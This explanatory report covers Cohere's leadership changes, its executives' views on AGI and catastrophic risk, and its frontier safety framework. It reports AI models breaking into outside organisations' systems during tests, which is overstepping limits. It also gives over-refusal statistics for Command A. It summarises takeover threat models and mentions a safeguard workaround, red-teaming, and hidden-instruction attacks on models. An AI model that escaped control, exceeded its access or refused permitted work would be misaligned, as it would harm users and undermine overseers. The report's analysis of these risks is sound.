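# Cohere's executives and research leaders beyond the founders, and their stance on AI risk

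## Who runs Cohere alongside its founders

Cohere is a Canadian company that develops large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, and sells them to businesses and governments. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded it in Toronto in 2019, and Gomez is its chief executive. Its main products are the Command models, which generate text, the Embed and Rerank models, which search a customer's documents, and North, a platform for office staff to build AI agents. These agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployment, in which the customer runs a model on its own servers or private cloud and Cohere cannot see how it is used.

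Cohere's typical customer is a large organisation with strict rules about its data, such as a bank, a telecoms company or a ministry. The company counted 300 customers in October 2026, twenty times as many as a year earlier. They include Bell Canada, the Royal Bank of Canada, TD Bank, Fujitsu and PwC, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026), a news report on Cohere's finances. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of running contracts, grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. Sacra estimates it at US$240 million for 2025. Cohere had about 450 employees in the summer of 2025. It presents itself as a supplier of sovereign AI, which a country or organisation can run under its own control, without depending on a foreign provider.

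Investors have put a lot of money behind that idea. On 29 October 2026 Cohere (2026) announced the initial close of its Series E financing round, with a target of up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Dina, citing Bloomberg, puts the company's value at US$20.5 billion before the new money and the round at up to US$5 billion. The two valuations agree after adding the new money to Bloomberg's figure and converting currencies. The round was still open, and Cohere declined to say how much of the target investors had committed, though its finance chief told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". The companies of Schwarz Group, the German retailer behind Lidl and Kaufland, lead the round, and the Canadian government agreed to put in up to US$1.14 billion. By 2 November Cohere had also said it expected to spend more than C$4 billion on research and computing infrastructure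 in Canada between 2024 and 2031, and to provide over 1,500 jobs there.

Schwarz Group also owns shares in Aleph Alpha, the German AI company with which Cohere is merging. The two firms announced the plan in April 2026 and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. They call it a merger, but Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, cites a source familiar with the deal who described it as a purchase by Cohere, the larger partner. The combined company will keep Cohere's name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. In September, the deal still needed regulatory approval and was due to close later in 2026. No closing had been announced by early December.

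Three terms are common in discussions of AI risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm from AI, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a system. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for finding and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Cohere published its own, the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, in February 2025. Several of Cohere's senior staff at the time have since moved or left.

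### Commercial and financial leaders

Martin Kon was president and chief operating officer until August 2025. He joined in February 2023 from YouTube, where he was chief financial officer, and had earlier been a partner at the consultancies Oliver Wyman and Boston Consulting Group. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle*, published by the Canadian business publication The Logic, that Kon oversaw revenue and fundraising and took part in meetings with key clients and investors. He also represented the company alongside the founders at conferences and in meetings with policymakers, so his statements about AI in those years were more than private opinions.

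Cohere did not say at the time whether anyone would replace him. As of August 2026, its list of executives has no president or chief operating officer. Judging by the titles on that list, others took over parts of his work, with François Chadwick taking finance and Frank O'Dowd taking revenue.

Chadwick became Cohere's first chief financial officer in August 2025. He oversees finance and business operations from San Francisco. Cohere introduced him as the former "acting CFO" of Uber, the ride-hailing company, while Hemmadi gave his job there as global head of tax and accounting. According to his LinkedIn profile, as reported by the trade publication CFO Dive, he began as an outside financial and tax adviser in 2011 and rose to vice-president of finance, tax and accounting before leaving in 2021. The vice-presidency was probably his permanent job and the acting post temporary, so calling him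 Uber's former CFO without the qualifier would overstate his role. He helped take Uber public. From May 2021 he was chief financial officer of Volta Charging, which ran charging stations for electric cars, and then of the defence company Shield AI. He joined Cohere from the accounting firm KPMG, where he was a partner.

Far less is publicly known about O'Dowd. Cohere lists him as chief revenue and commercial officer but doesn't say when he started or where he worked before. His title covers sales and commercial terms, and so includes the contracts under which customers run Cohere's models where the company can't see how they are used.

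Cohere will again have a chief operating officer when its merger with Aleph Alpha closes. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will take the post, and Cohere says he will lead its "global operating model and organizational scaling". Scheer founded fable+, a data analytics company, and worked at the consultancy Accenture. The Decoder, a German technology news site, reports that he was Aleph Alpha's chief growth officer before he became co-chief executive in the autumn of 2025, when the founder, Jonas Andrulis, had to give up that role.

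### Research and technology leaders

Phil Blunsom is the longest-serving of the current technical leaders. He was a professor at Oxford and a principal researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before joining Cohere as chief scientist in April 2022. That date is less certain than the others here because it comes from labindex, an unofficial directory that still lists his old title. He was chief scientist when Cohere published its safety framework, which gives whoever holds that post power over releases. In August 2025 he became chief technology officer, replacing Saurabh Baji, who had taken the job only that March and left the company after about five months in the role.

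Joelle Pineau became Cohere's first chief AI officer in the same month. She is a professor of computer science at McGill University and a core member of Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal. In September 2017 she joined Facebook (now Meta) to open a Montréal laboratory for its Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR), and she later led the whole group as vice-president of AI research. FAIR helped develop the first of Meta's Llama language models. The Associated Press (2025) reported her resignation in April 2025, and she left at the end of May. She had other offers, but told Hemmadi (2025) in an interview for *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau* that she chose Cohere because it focuses on business uses, takes care in developing and deploying the technology, can train large models, and is Canadian.

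Accounts of Joelle Pineau's job agree that she leads research but differ on her role in products and policy. Hemmadi wrote that she leads the research that improves Cohere's technology and advises on new products. *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*, a report by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, describes her as directing both research and product development. *Cohere hires long-time Meta research head Joelle Pineau*, a TechCrunch report of 14 August 2025, describes the broadest role, with charge of AI strategy across the research, product and policy teams, though this need not mean she runs the policy team day to day.

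How she and Blunsom divide their work is harder to establish. Cohere's August 2025 announcement covered her appointment but not his promotion, which the company confirmed separately to BetaKit without describing his duties. Their titles suggest a common division, in which the chief AI officer decides what to research and how AI fits the company's strategy, and the chief technology officer is responsible for building and running the systems. Both are on the executive team, and public accounts don't indicate that either reports to the other. The same executive list has no chief scientist. Cohere may have dropped the title or given it to someone below that level, but the post matters because the safety framework gives it powers over releases.

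Pineau also oversees Cohere Labs, the company's non-profit research arm, founded in 2022. It studies basic problems in machine learning with outside researchers and publishes much of its work. Sara Hooker led it from the start, after five years as a research scientist at Google. She announced her departure in August 2025, stayed through September to handle applications for a scholarship programme, and then co-founded a company, Adaption Labs.

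Her successor, Marzieh Fadaee, works from Amsterdam. Fadaee had led language research at the Dutch start-up Zeta Alpha and joined Cohere as a senior research scientist in early 2023. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* reports that she was promoted in September 2025 and said she wanted to work with Pineau on the laboratory's "next chapter". BetaKit asked Cohere about its strategy for the laboratory but had received no answer by publication.

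Cohere's most recent addition on the research side, Marc Bellemare, came from Reliant AI, a company of just over 30 people in Montréal and Berlin that processes data for drug makers. Cohere bought Reliant in May 2026. According to BetaKit's *Cohere acquires second company with German ties in Reliant AI*, Bellemare, Reliant's chief scientific officer, became Cohere's vice-president of modelling, and its chief executive, Karl Moritz Hermann, took charge of adapting Cohere's AI to particular industries. Bellemare works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Mila's *Marc Gendron-Bellemare*, a profile under his full surname, traces his career from DeepMind in Britain to Google Brain in Montréal, where he led the reinforcement learning team. He worked on the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari games for testing learning programs, and on methods that predict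 the full range of rewards an action might bring instead of only the average. BetaKit and Mila don't say whether he reports to Pineau or Blunsom.

Aleph Alpha co-founder Samuel Weinbach is to become Cohere's chief research officer when the companies' merger closes. Pineau has led research since 2025, so she and Weinbach will have to divide their duties, and the companies did not settle how in their September announcements.

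### The reshuffle of August 2025

Five of Cohere's senior posts changed hands, came into being or fell vacant within about seven weeks of 2025. The founders kept theirs throughout.

Hooker announced on 11 August that she would leave Cohere Labs. On 14 August Cohere announced US$500 million of new financing at a valuation of US$6.8 billion, along with the hiring of Pineau and Chadwick for two new jobs. Patrick Pichette, a partner at Inovia Capital, which co-led the round, was to join the board. Cohere also confirmed to BetaKit that Baji was leaving and that Blunsom would succeed him as chief technology officer. On 28 August, The Logic reported that Kon was stepping down. Cohere promoted Fadaee in September. It also raised a further US$100 million that month, as BetaKit reported in *Cohere’s valuation hits $7 billion USD following $100-million round extension*.

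The company was under some pressure when it made these changes. TechCrunch reported that Cohere's models had fallen behind the best available and that its business had grown more slowly than its competitors', and described Pineau's hiring as an attempt to revamp the AI work. BetaKit confirmed that annualised revenue had passed US$100 million in May 2025, almost three times the March 2024 level but reportedly far below the company's earlier forecasts.

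Kon's departure is the only one for which there are two accounts. Sources with knowledge of the matter told Hemmadi that Cohere had discussed with investors the possibility that Kon would leave the post. The Logic granted them anonymity because they were not authorized to speak publicly. Josh Gartner, Cohere's head of communications, said that Kon himself had decided to step away after leading the company through three large fundraisings in two years. The accounts can both be true, since a company may discuss an executive's exit with investors because he has said he wants to go, and the sources did not claim that anyone had pushed Kon out. Their account does make it less likely that the decision was sudden.

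Kon stayed on the board and became a senior adviser, and the company said he would remain involved in daily operations. BetaKit reported the change under the headline *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team*. His board seat still gave him a formal part in overseeing the company, so the change reduced his public role but did not clearly end his influence.

### Security and the present team

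Cohere named Jaya Baloo its first chief information security officer on 12 November 2026. She co-founded AISLE, a cybersecurity company that Cohere is proposing to buy. The announcement links her job to demand from governments, operators of critical infrastructure and regulated businesses for AI that runs inside their own environments and meets strict security requirements. Her field is protecting systems and data. This is different from deciding whether a model's own abilities make it dangerous, although the two overlap where someone might steal a model or use it in an attack.

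In August 2026, Cohere's listed executive team was Pineau, Blunsom, Chadwick, O'Dowd and Nora Beatty, the senior vice-president for people operations, alongside the three founders. Baloo has since joined the company's leadership. By early December 2026, there were no reports of anyone leaving that group, and Chadwick was still speaking to the press as chief financial officer at the end of October.

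| Name | Role at Cohere | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Kon | President and chief operating officer | February 2023 | August 2025 |
| Martin Kon | Senior adviser; remains on the board | August 2025 | None reported |
| François Chadwick | Chief financial officer | August 2025 | In post |
| Frank O'Dowd | Chief revenue and commercial officer | By August 2026 | In post |
| Phil Blunsom | Chief scientist | April 2022 | August 2025 |
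| Phil Blunsom | Chief technology officer | August 2025 | In post |
| Saurabh Baji | Chief technology officer | March 2025 | August 2025 |
| Joelle Pineau | Chief AI officer | August 2025 | In post |
| Sara Hooker | Head of Cohere Labs | 2022 | September 2025 |
| Marzieh Fadaee | Head of Cohere Labs | September 2025 | None reported |
| Marc Bellemare | Vice-president of modelling | May 2026 | In post |
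| Jaya Baloo | Chief information security officer | November 2026 | In post |
| Ilhan Scheer | Chief operating officer | When the merger closes | – |
| Samuel Weinbach | Chief research officer | When the merger closes | – |

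## What Cohere's leaders say about AGI and AI risk

Cohere's executives mostly treat AGI as a distraction from selling useful software. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer, told the news agency AFP in May 2026 that the company's slogan is "ROI over AGI", where ROI means return on investment. "We don't spend a lot of time talking about AGI," she said in the interview, which The Star published as *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*.

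Pineau complained that some people had "essentially made people scared of AI" instead of helping them understand the real risks. She named job disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security as real risks, all of which worry Cohere's customers in finance, health care and government. She was also calm about Chinese models. She said malicious code could hide in software that an AI writes, but any developer could put it there, so customers should take the same precautions whatever a model's origin. In the published interview, she neither gave odds for a catastrophe nor called one impossible.

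Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research laboratory until September 2025, had made a related complaint three years earlier. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Canadian pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, but Hooker did not. In June she told a Toronto conference that the statement's brevity was one reason, as Brownell (2023) reported in *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*. She wanted researchers to explain AI's present risks and promise to policymakers in more depth than a sentence that speakers could recite on stage, which someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility could also want.

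Other senior colleagues, including Phil Blunsom, Martin Kon, Marzieh Fadaee and Jaya Baloo, may not share Pineau's and Hooker's views, and their job titles aren't evidence of what they think.

### The founders' line since 2023

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive, has gone further than either woman. In June 2023 he told the Financial Times that constant debate about a superintelligent AGI causing human extinction was "an absurd use of our time". He thought an AGI takeover exceptionally improbable, according to Mollman (2023) in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*. He also dismissed an open letter's call for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems as "not plausibly implementable". He worried more about fake social media accounts that could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, and about chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

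That November OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him five days later. Gomez responded with a letter to Cohere's staff. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Cohere CEO Slams Effective Altruism After OpenAI Drama* (2023), he criticised both people overly concerned with an AI doomsday and the "self righteousness" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI.

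Gomez was still sceptical in June 2024, when he predicted that AI would take "a while to exceed human capabilities uniformly". In *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios*, Deschamps quotes him describing AI that improves itself, manipulates people and seizes power as "a sci-fi narrative". Gomez did not expect people to lose jobs, though he conceded that some sectors would shrink.

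His co-founder Nick Frosst, who once worked for Hinton at Google, took a similar position in September 2025, when he accused Altman on the podcast 20VC of being "academically disingenuous" for promoting AI's power while warning that it might threaten humanity. BetaKit's *“Academically disingenuous”: Cohere co-founder calls out Sam Altman for AGI hype* reports that Frosst defined AGI as "treating a computer like a person". In June 2026 he told an AI safety school in Toronto that machines escaping their servers or becoming self-aware were unrealistic scenarios, according to CIFAR (2026), the Canadian research organisation that ran the school.

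Gomez changed his position that same month. Asked whether AGI had already arrived, he answered "in many respects, yes" on Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026). He said AI could exceed people at almost any problem its developers applied it to. He had also become less sure about AI's effect on jobs. He hoped that cheaper work would create more demand for workers, but said AI resembles people much more closely than a loom does and might displace more workers than the loom did. He said governments should prepare retraining programmes and perhaps job guarantees or a basic income.

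### How close AGI is

People who dismiss AI doom often treat three claims as one: that AGI is far off, that a catastrophe is improbable, and that talking about catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Any of these could be true without the others. In April 2023, for example, Gomez thought superhuman AI was entirely possible but an AI takeover was almost unthinkable.

Frosst makes the best argument that AGI is far off. He doubts that training language models with more and more computing power will produce it. His example was OpenAI's GPT-5, which his podcast host thought was worse than its predecessor despite the extra computing power. He added that a shortage of data limits improvement.

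Progress since then makes a long wait much less likely. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At the same pace, it would grow about tenfold in another year, to some 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. These results show that progress has not stalled, but they don't show that AI can do nearly all intellectual work, because METR's tasks are largely software work and the 27-hour result comes from tasks with checkable answers.

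Frosst could still be right that computing power alone will never produce AGI. But developers also improve models in other ways, and Gomez agreed when his interviewer on Newcomer Pod gave the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If such methods are enough, AGI could arrive soon.

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, predicted in Toronto in November 2026 that AI may also speed up its own development (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). Gomez had classed this idea, among others, as science fiction two years earlier.

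Gomez now makes a narrower claim. He told Newcomer Pod that models are good enough for about 90% of what businesses want, and that the last 10% will take a decade or more of technical work. Most companies haven't caught up with models from a year or two ago. This is a sound reason for a company that sells to businesses not to pursue AGI, but it has little bearing on how dangerous AI is, because criminals and hostile states can misuse the newest models even if businesses are still learning to use older ones.

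### How likely a catastrophe is

In that April 2023 interview, Gomez told The Logic why he doubted an AI takeover. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023) describes a scenario in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory and so acquires a physical form. Gomez replied that nothing like this could happen unless people first connected AI to nearly every critical system they depend on, and he called the logistics of that "virtually unthinkable". Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, instead expected people to find ways of making AI safe, as they had with earlier technologies.

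Such access is easier to imagine now. By September 2026 Gomez was describing Cohere's own systems as running "inside banks, telecommunications networks, and defense ministries", and he expects machines to do most of the work in large, established organisations. No single system controls all of these places, and private deployment keeps each customer's copy separate, which should limit how far one failure can spread. But customers are granting access one by one, for ordinary business reasons, so AI could gain wide access without anyone deciding to grant it all at once. LeCun's argument depends on safeguards improving as fast as the models do, but a time horizon that doubles every few months leaves little time to build them.

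Frosst's examples of unrealistic scenarios also leave out part of what worries the other side. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them can't. This doesn't require self-awareness. Escape is also no longer purely hypothetical, since Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, though none of these incidents came close to a takeover.

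Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He was speaking at an annual lecture series that Hinton organises. Hinton has argued that an existential crisis becomes more likely as AI improves. CBS News quoted Bengio's warning in the title of a November 2026 piece, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Bengio has also written an open letter asking workers at the leading AI companies to consider leaving, according to Scott (2026) in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*.

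These are all judgements, and nobody can measure the probability directly. Christiano may well be wrong about the next three years. Still, when researchers of this standing disagree so widely, there is little basis for confidence that a takeover is extremely unlikely. Even a chance of a few per cent would justify expensive precautions against a harm this large.

### Whether the talk crowds out present harms

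Cohere's people make the distraction argument more consistently than any other. Gomez said in 2023 that he was "nervous" that real concerns would get "washed out" by ideas from science fiction. Lawmakers have limited time, and they can't tell from a warning about extinction what to put in a bill, whereas a warning about fake accounts or medical chatbots suggests specific rules. Hooker's complaint about one-sentence statements is strongest on this point. Nicole Janssen, co-chief executive of the Canadian AI company AltaML, told Snyder much the same, that a focus on existential risk draws attention away from finding solutions.

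Gomez, Hooker and Pineau offered no data in these interviews on whether alarm about existential risk holds back regulation. Events in 2026 don't fit that prediction and, if anything, point the other way. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing pressure for rules in September, just as talk of existential risk was becoming mainstream. The two may have had a common cause, and rules written with extinction in mind could still do nothing for someone who has lost a job.

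Present harms and catastrophic risks also overlap. Cyberattacks already harm Cohere's customers and could be catastrophic at a large enough scale. Better security against theft and misuse would help with both. Present harms may deserve more attention than they get, but it doesn't follow that catastrophic risk is small. If that risk is real, time spent on it is not wasted.

### Commercial interests on both sides

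Cohere has business reasons to play down AGI. Gomez says the company is "not trying to compete at the very frontier" because a spending contest there is "a losing race". A customer who believes AGI is near might prefer to buy from a company trying to build it. Cohere also gains if governments regulate its kind of business lightly. As early as September 2023, Gomez told Axios that companies selling to businesses need different rules from those selling to consumers.

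Companies that warn of disaster may also be acting in their own interest. Warning about a product's power can help advertise it, and strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Pineau hinted at the advertising benefit when AFP asked whether talk of doom might bring Cohere more publicity and investment. "Maybe we'd get a lot more air time," she said, and joked about trying "some spicy takes once in a while".

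Self-interest explains some speakers' statements better than others'. Hinton has invested in Cohere and stands to gain if its reassuring message succeeds, yet he argues against that message, so his warnings are hard to attribute to self-interest. Cohere's interest in its message does not make the message false, and Gomez's remark that AGI has arrived in many respects does not obviously help his company.

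### Pineau on the block of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, issued an export control order against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. The order gave Cohere an unusually good sales argument. Anthropic said the order gave no specific reasons, and guessed that officials had learned of a way to get around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

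Pineau told Bloomberg on 15 June that the US decision to block Anthropic's latest models had introduced volatility and that customers wanted technology they could predict and control. She said Cohere had received a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses looking for additional suppliers (quoted in Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). Governments outside the US and China were also contacting the company because they were worried about losing access. Pineau had described this risk a month earlier, when she told AFP that some customers feared "getting locked out of US tech solutions".

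The remarks quoted there describe the block as a supply problem and don't address whether the models were dangerous enough to justify it. A model on a customer's own servers keeps running when a foreign government objects, but for the same reason its developer may be unable to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. This is even more true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, Cohere signed a letter organised by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in support of these models. Anthropic was the only one of the biggest AI companies that did not sign, according to Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

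### Gomez's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and asked the US government to relax antitrust law so that companies could work together on safety. Antitrust law forbids cartels, in which competitors agree to limit output or fix prices. On 13 September Cohere published a reply under Gomez's name, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, subtitled "AI Needs Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel".

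Gomez opens the post by asking whether a few dominant companies should set safety standards for the world and also decide how fast the technology advances. He accuses them of using fear to win exemptions from competition rules. He also writes that "AI needs guardrails" and that he does not "downplay the risks", giving the example that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving.

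He supports the charge with two cases. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three credit rating firms without publishing how others could qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced their vehicles because these were complex and safety-critical.

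The carmakers are the closer parallel, because they used safety as a reason to control a market. The rating firms were paid by the companies they rated and understated the danger, whereas Amodei is warning of danger and asking for restraint. The rating firms' history is a good argument for independent evaluators with published criteria, but a weaker one against slowing down, because a government could order a slowdown without letting any company write the rules.

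Two days later, Gomez responded to Amodei's request at an investment summit in Toronto. He said people should be on alert when any chief executive asks for an exemption from laws against cartels, as reported in Le Journal de Joliette's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026). He called the risks real, but objected to leaving safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley", a phrase quoted in The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). He also challenged doomsday predictions that same week at the ALL IN conference, according to Kervin (2026), in *AI companies need to show their work*.

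Others shared his suspicion of the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they still want safety talks and propose a way to structure them. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. An allegation based on such statements doesn't establish that a pact exists. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel could form, because technology executives compete too fiercely and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to join one.

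Gomez favors cooperation between governments over company-led rules. After meeting G7 leaders in June, he told Fortune (2026) that they and the AI executives present largely agreed that democratic countries should coordinate on standards. French Tech Journal's *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race* reports that he also described a shared sense that democracies need to deploy AI faster. He therefore disagrees with Amodei about how fast to deploy AI as well as about who should make the rules.

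## How Cohere's safety framework of February 2025 works

Cohere's leaders would rather discuss present harms than hypothetical catastrophes, and the company's safety framework reflects this preference. Cohere published version 1.0 on 11 February 2025, as part of the commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) wrote that it focused on practical problems that businesses and governments already face when they use AI, and was "not focused on speculative risks".

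The framework has three principles. Under "evidenced risks", Cohere works on dangers that are already known, measurable or observable. Under "assessed in context", the company judges a risk by how it and its customers use a model. Under "holistically managed", it builds safety and security work into development from the start. The first principle matters most for catastrophic risk, because a danger that nobody has yet measured may never reach the framework's later steps.

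The framework has five components: risk identification, risk assessment and mitigation, risk assurance (tests that show whether safeguards work), transparency, and research with outside partners. A model goes through the first three before release. Transparency covers what Cohere publishes, such as model documentation, and the research component covers its support for outside researchers, who can get subsidised access to its models.

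### How Cohere sorts and rates risks

Cohere identifies risks by looking at what language models do well and where they tend to fail, then sorts those risks into two groups. The first is malicious use, in which people deliberately seek harmful output, for example to commit cybercrime. The second is unintended harm from ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts a person or a group. Cohere also looks for ways attackers could target the model and the systems around it, such as planting bad examples in the training data, stealing the model, or hiding instructions in a document that the model reads.

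Cohere then rates how likely and how severe each harm would be in the settings where business customers would use the model. Its four examples, which it calls illustrative, are discriminatory output, insecure code, child sexual abuse material and malware.

In the discrimination example, a human resources manager uses a model to summarise résumés and relies on the summaries when deciding whom to hire. The model might describe equally qualified applicants differently because of their race or gender. Cohere rates the likelihood as high, citing a large body of research. It also rates the severity as high, because an applicant could lose a job opportunity and whole groups could lose out if many employers used the model.

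Cohere has tested for this harm. *Command A* (2025), its technical report on the model of the same name, describes an experiment that changed the race or gender on a résumé and checked whether the model's summary changed in tone or readability. Changing the gender made no meaningful difference. Changing the race made a meaningful difference in about 1% of comparisons, compared with about 4% for a smaller model, Command R7B. The method comes from *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) by Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who interviewed companies that use language models in hiring. They also studied the earlier step in which software selects résumés for a vacancy. According to *Command A*, that step affects overall fairness more than the summaries do. Cohere says its search model also did best on that step.

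In the malware example, someone prompts a model to write code that could spread malicious software. Cohere rates the severity as high to very high because cybercrime can cause widespread financial loss and identity theft. It rates the likelihood as low because businesses usually control what employees may do with company systems.

That reasoning applies best to an employee at a well-run company. It applies less well to an intruder with an employee's stolen password, and not at all to people who get the model outside a business. Cohere accepts that a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. *Command A* also describes a "default" setting, which includes open-weight releases, where the company can't control how people deploy the model.

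Cohere gives no formula for combining likelihood and severity, and neither rating can block a release. The ratings also don't fully determine its safety priorities. Command A's safety training concentrates on violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and sexual content, but not malware, which Cohere's *Usage Policy* bans. The policy also bans automated employment decisions but exempts back-office work such as summarising documents. This exemption probably covers the résumé example, although Cohere rates that harm as both likely and severe.

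### Safeguards from training to use

Cohere's safety work begins with the training data. The company tracks where data comes from, restricts who can access it, and rebalances datasets that represent some groups poorly. For Command A, it removed websites known for child abuse material or sexual content from the training data, and later trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests can also refuse harmless ones, which Cohere calls over-refusal. This can itself cause harm. For example, a model that more often declined to summarise résumés in languages other than English would disadvantage the applicants who wrote them. Cohere therefore also trains the model to answer harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

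The results for Command A were mostly good. *Command A* reports that the model responded safely to 70.4% of prompts Cohere chose because they might draw out harmful content, compared with 30.2% for the previous model, Command R+ Refresh. The rate of wrong refusals fell from 4.8% to 1.1% on XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, but rose from 5.3% to 7.1% on Cohere's internal test.

During development and after launch, red teams try to make the model misbehave. They may include outsiders such as NIST, the American standards agency, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. One exercise tested whether the model would still follow its safety instructions when they were reworded. Cohere turned the results into a test that it ran on later versions.

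Cohere protects its systems with several layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. Staff need more than a password to log in, and can reach sensitive systems only when their work requires it. Cohere restricts access to the trained parameters of unreleased models even more tightly. It delivers models to customers in containers, software packages that hold everything a program needs to run. Before a significant release, outside specialists try to break into these containers in a penetration test. According to Cohere's *Trust Center*, outsiders also test its live network and applications at least once a year. These tests can reveal how someone might steal a model or a customer's data, but they don't measure how much harm a person could do with the model's answers.

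Customers can adjust a model's behaviour with Safety Modes, which Cohere launched in August 2024 with the post *Introducing Safety Modes*. Each mode adds a written instruction to the prompt. In contextual mode, the default, the model may discuss violence or sex but must not provide anything that could lead to harm. In strict mode, it avoids such subjects. If a user asks for a gory account of how people died of the plague, a model in contextual mode describes the disease and a model in strict mode declines. Protections against core harms, such as child abuse material, apply in both modes.

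Cohere suggests strict mode for companies that give a model to a large workforce. But according to Cohere's technical documentation, *Safety Modes*, the software switches to contextual mode whenever a request includes tools or documents, whatever mode the customer has chosen. Searching company documents and running agents are among the main things Cohere's customers do, so strict mode is unavailable for much of their work. Cohere also warns that it has not optimised Safety Modes for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is on.

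### What Cohere can monitor

When customers use a model on Cohere's own servers, the company can watch for attempts to get harmful output and close the accounts responsible. In a private deployment, Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computers. Cohere says it works with these customers to make sure they understand that they are responsible for monitoring. It takes the same approach when customers use its models on cloud platforms that other companies manage.

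Cohere can still supply private customers with updated containers that fix security flaws. Its *Usage Policy* also lets it suspend or end a customer's access for abuse, but in a private deployment it would have to learn of the abuse from the customer or someone else.

This arrangement protects confidential data, but it also prevents Cohere from directly checking whether misuse is as rare as it assumes in the deployments that bring in most of its revenue.

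### The release rule

Shortly before launch, Cohere's modelling team runs a final evaluation of performance and safety. The team looks for regressions, which are test results worse than those of the previously released version. Cohere considers a model ready when its tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions", and calls this its "bright line" for an acceptable model.

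The rule has the advantage of relying on results that Cohere can measure rather than on predictions about future models. It also makes it harder to trade safety for better performance. Changing the tests could undermine the comparison, but Cohere can avoid this by running the older model on the new tests. The *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* gives results for those earlier models on BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 prompts that test for bias. For Command A, Cohere instead reported safety results on XSTest and internal tests, and included Command R+ Refresh in the comparison.

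However, the rule sets no fixed standard. Command R+ Refresh gave safe responses to only 30.2% of the prompts in Cohere's safety test. A successor that reached 31% would have met the rule on that measure, even though Command A showed that 70% was achievable.

Cohere also doesn't define "significant". The published over-refusal rates are consistent with an internal test of 170 prompts, so Command A's worse result probably reflects three extra refusals, which could be chance. Cohere used 500 measures to develop that model. Even if a new model were no worse on any of them, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 25, so someone has to judge which losses matter.

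Small losses could also add up over several releases. In the invented example below, Cohere ignores any fall of less than two percentage points, and each version loses 1.5 points.

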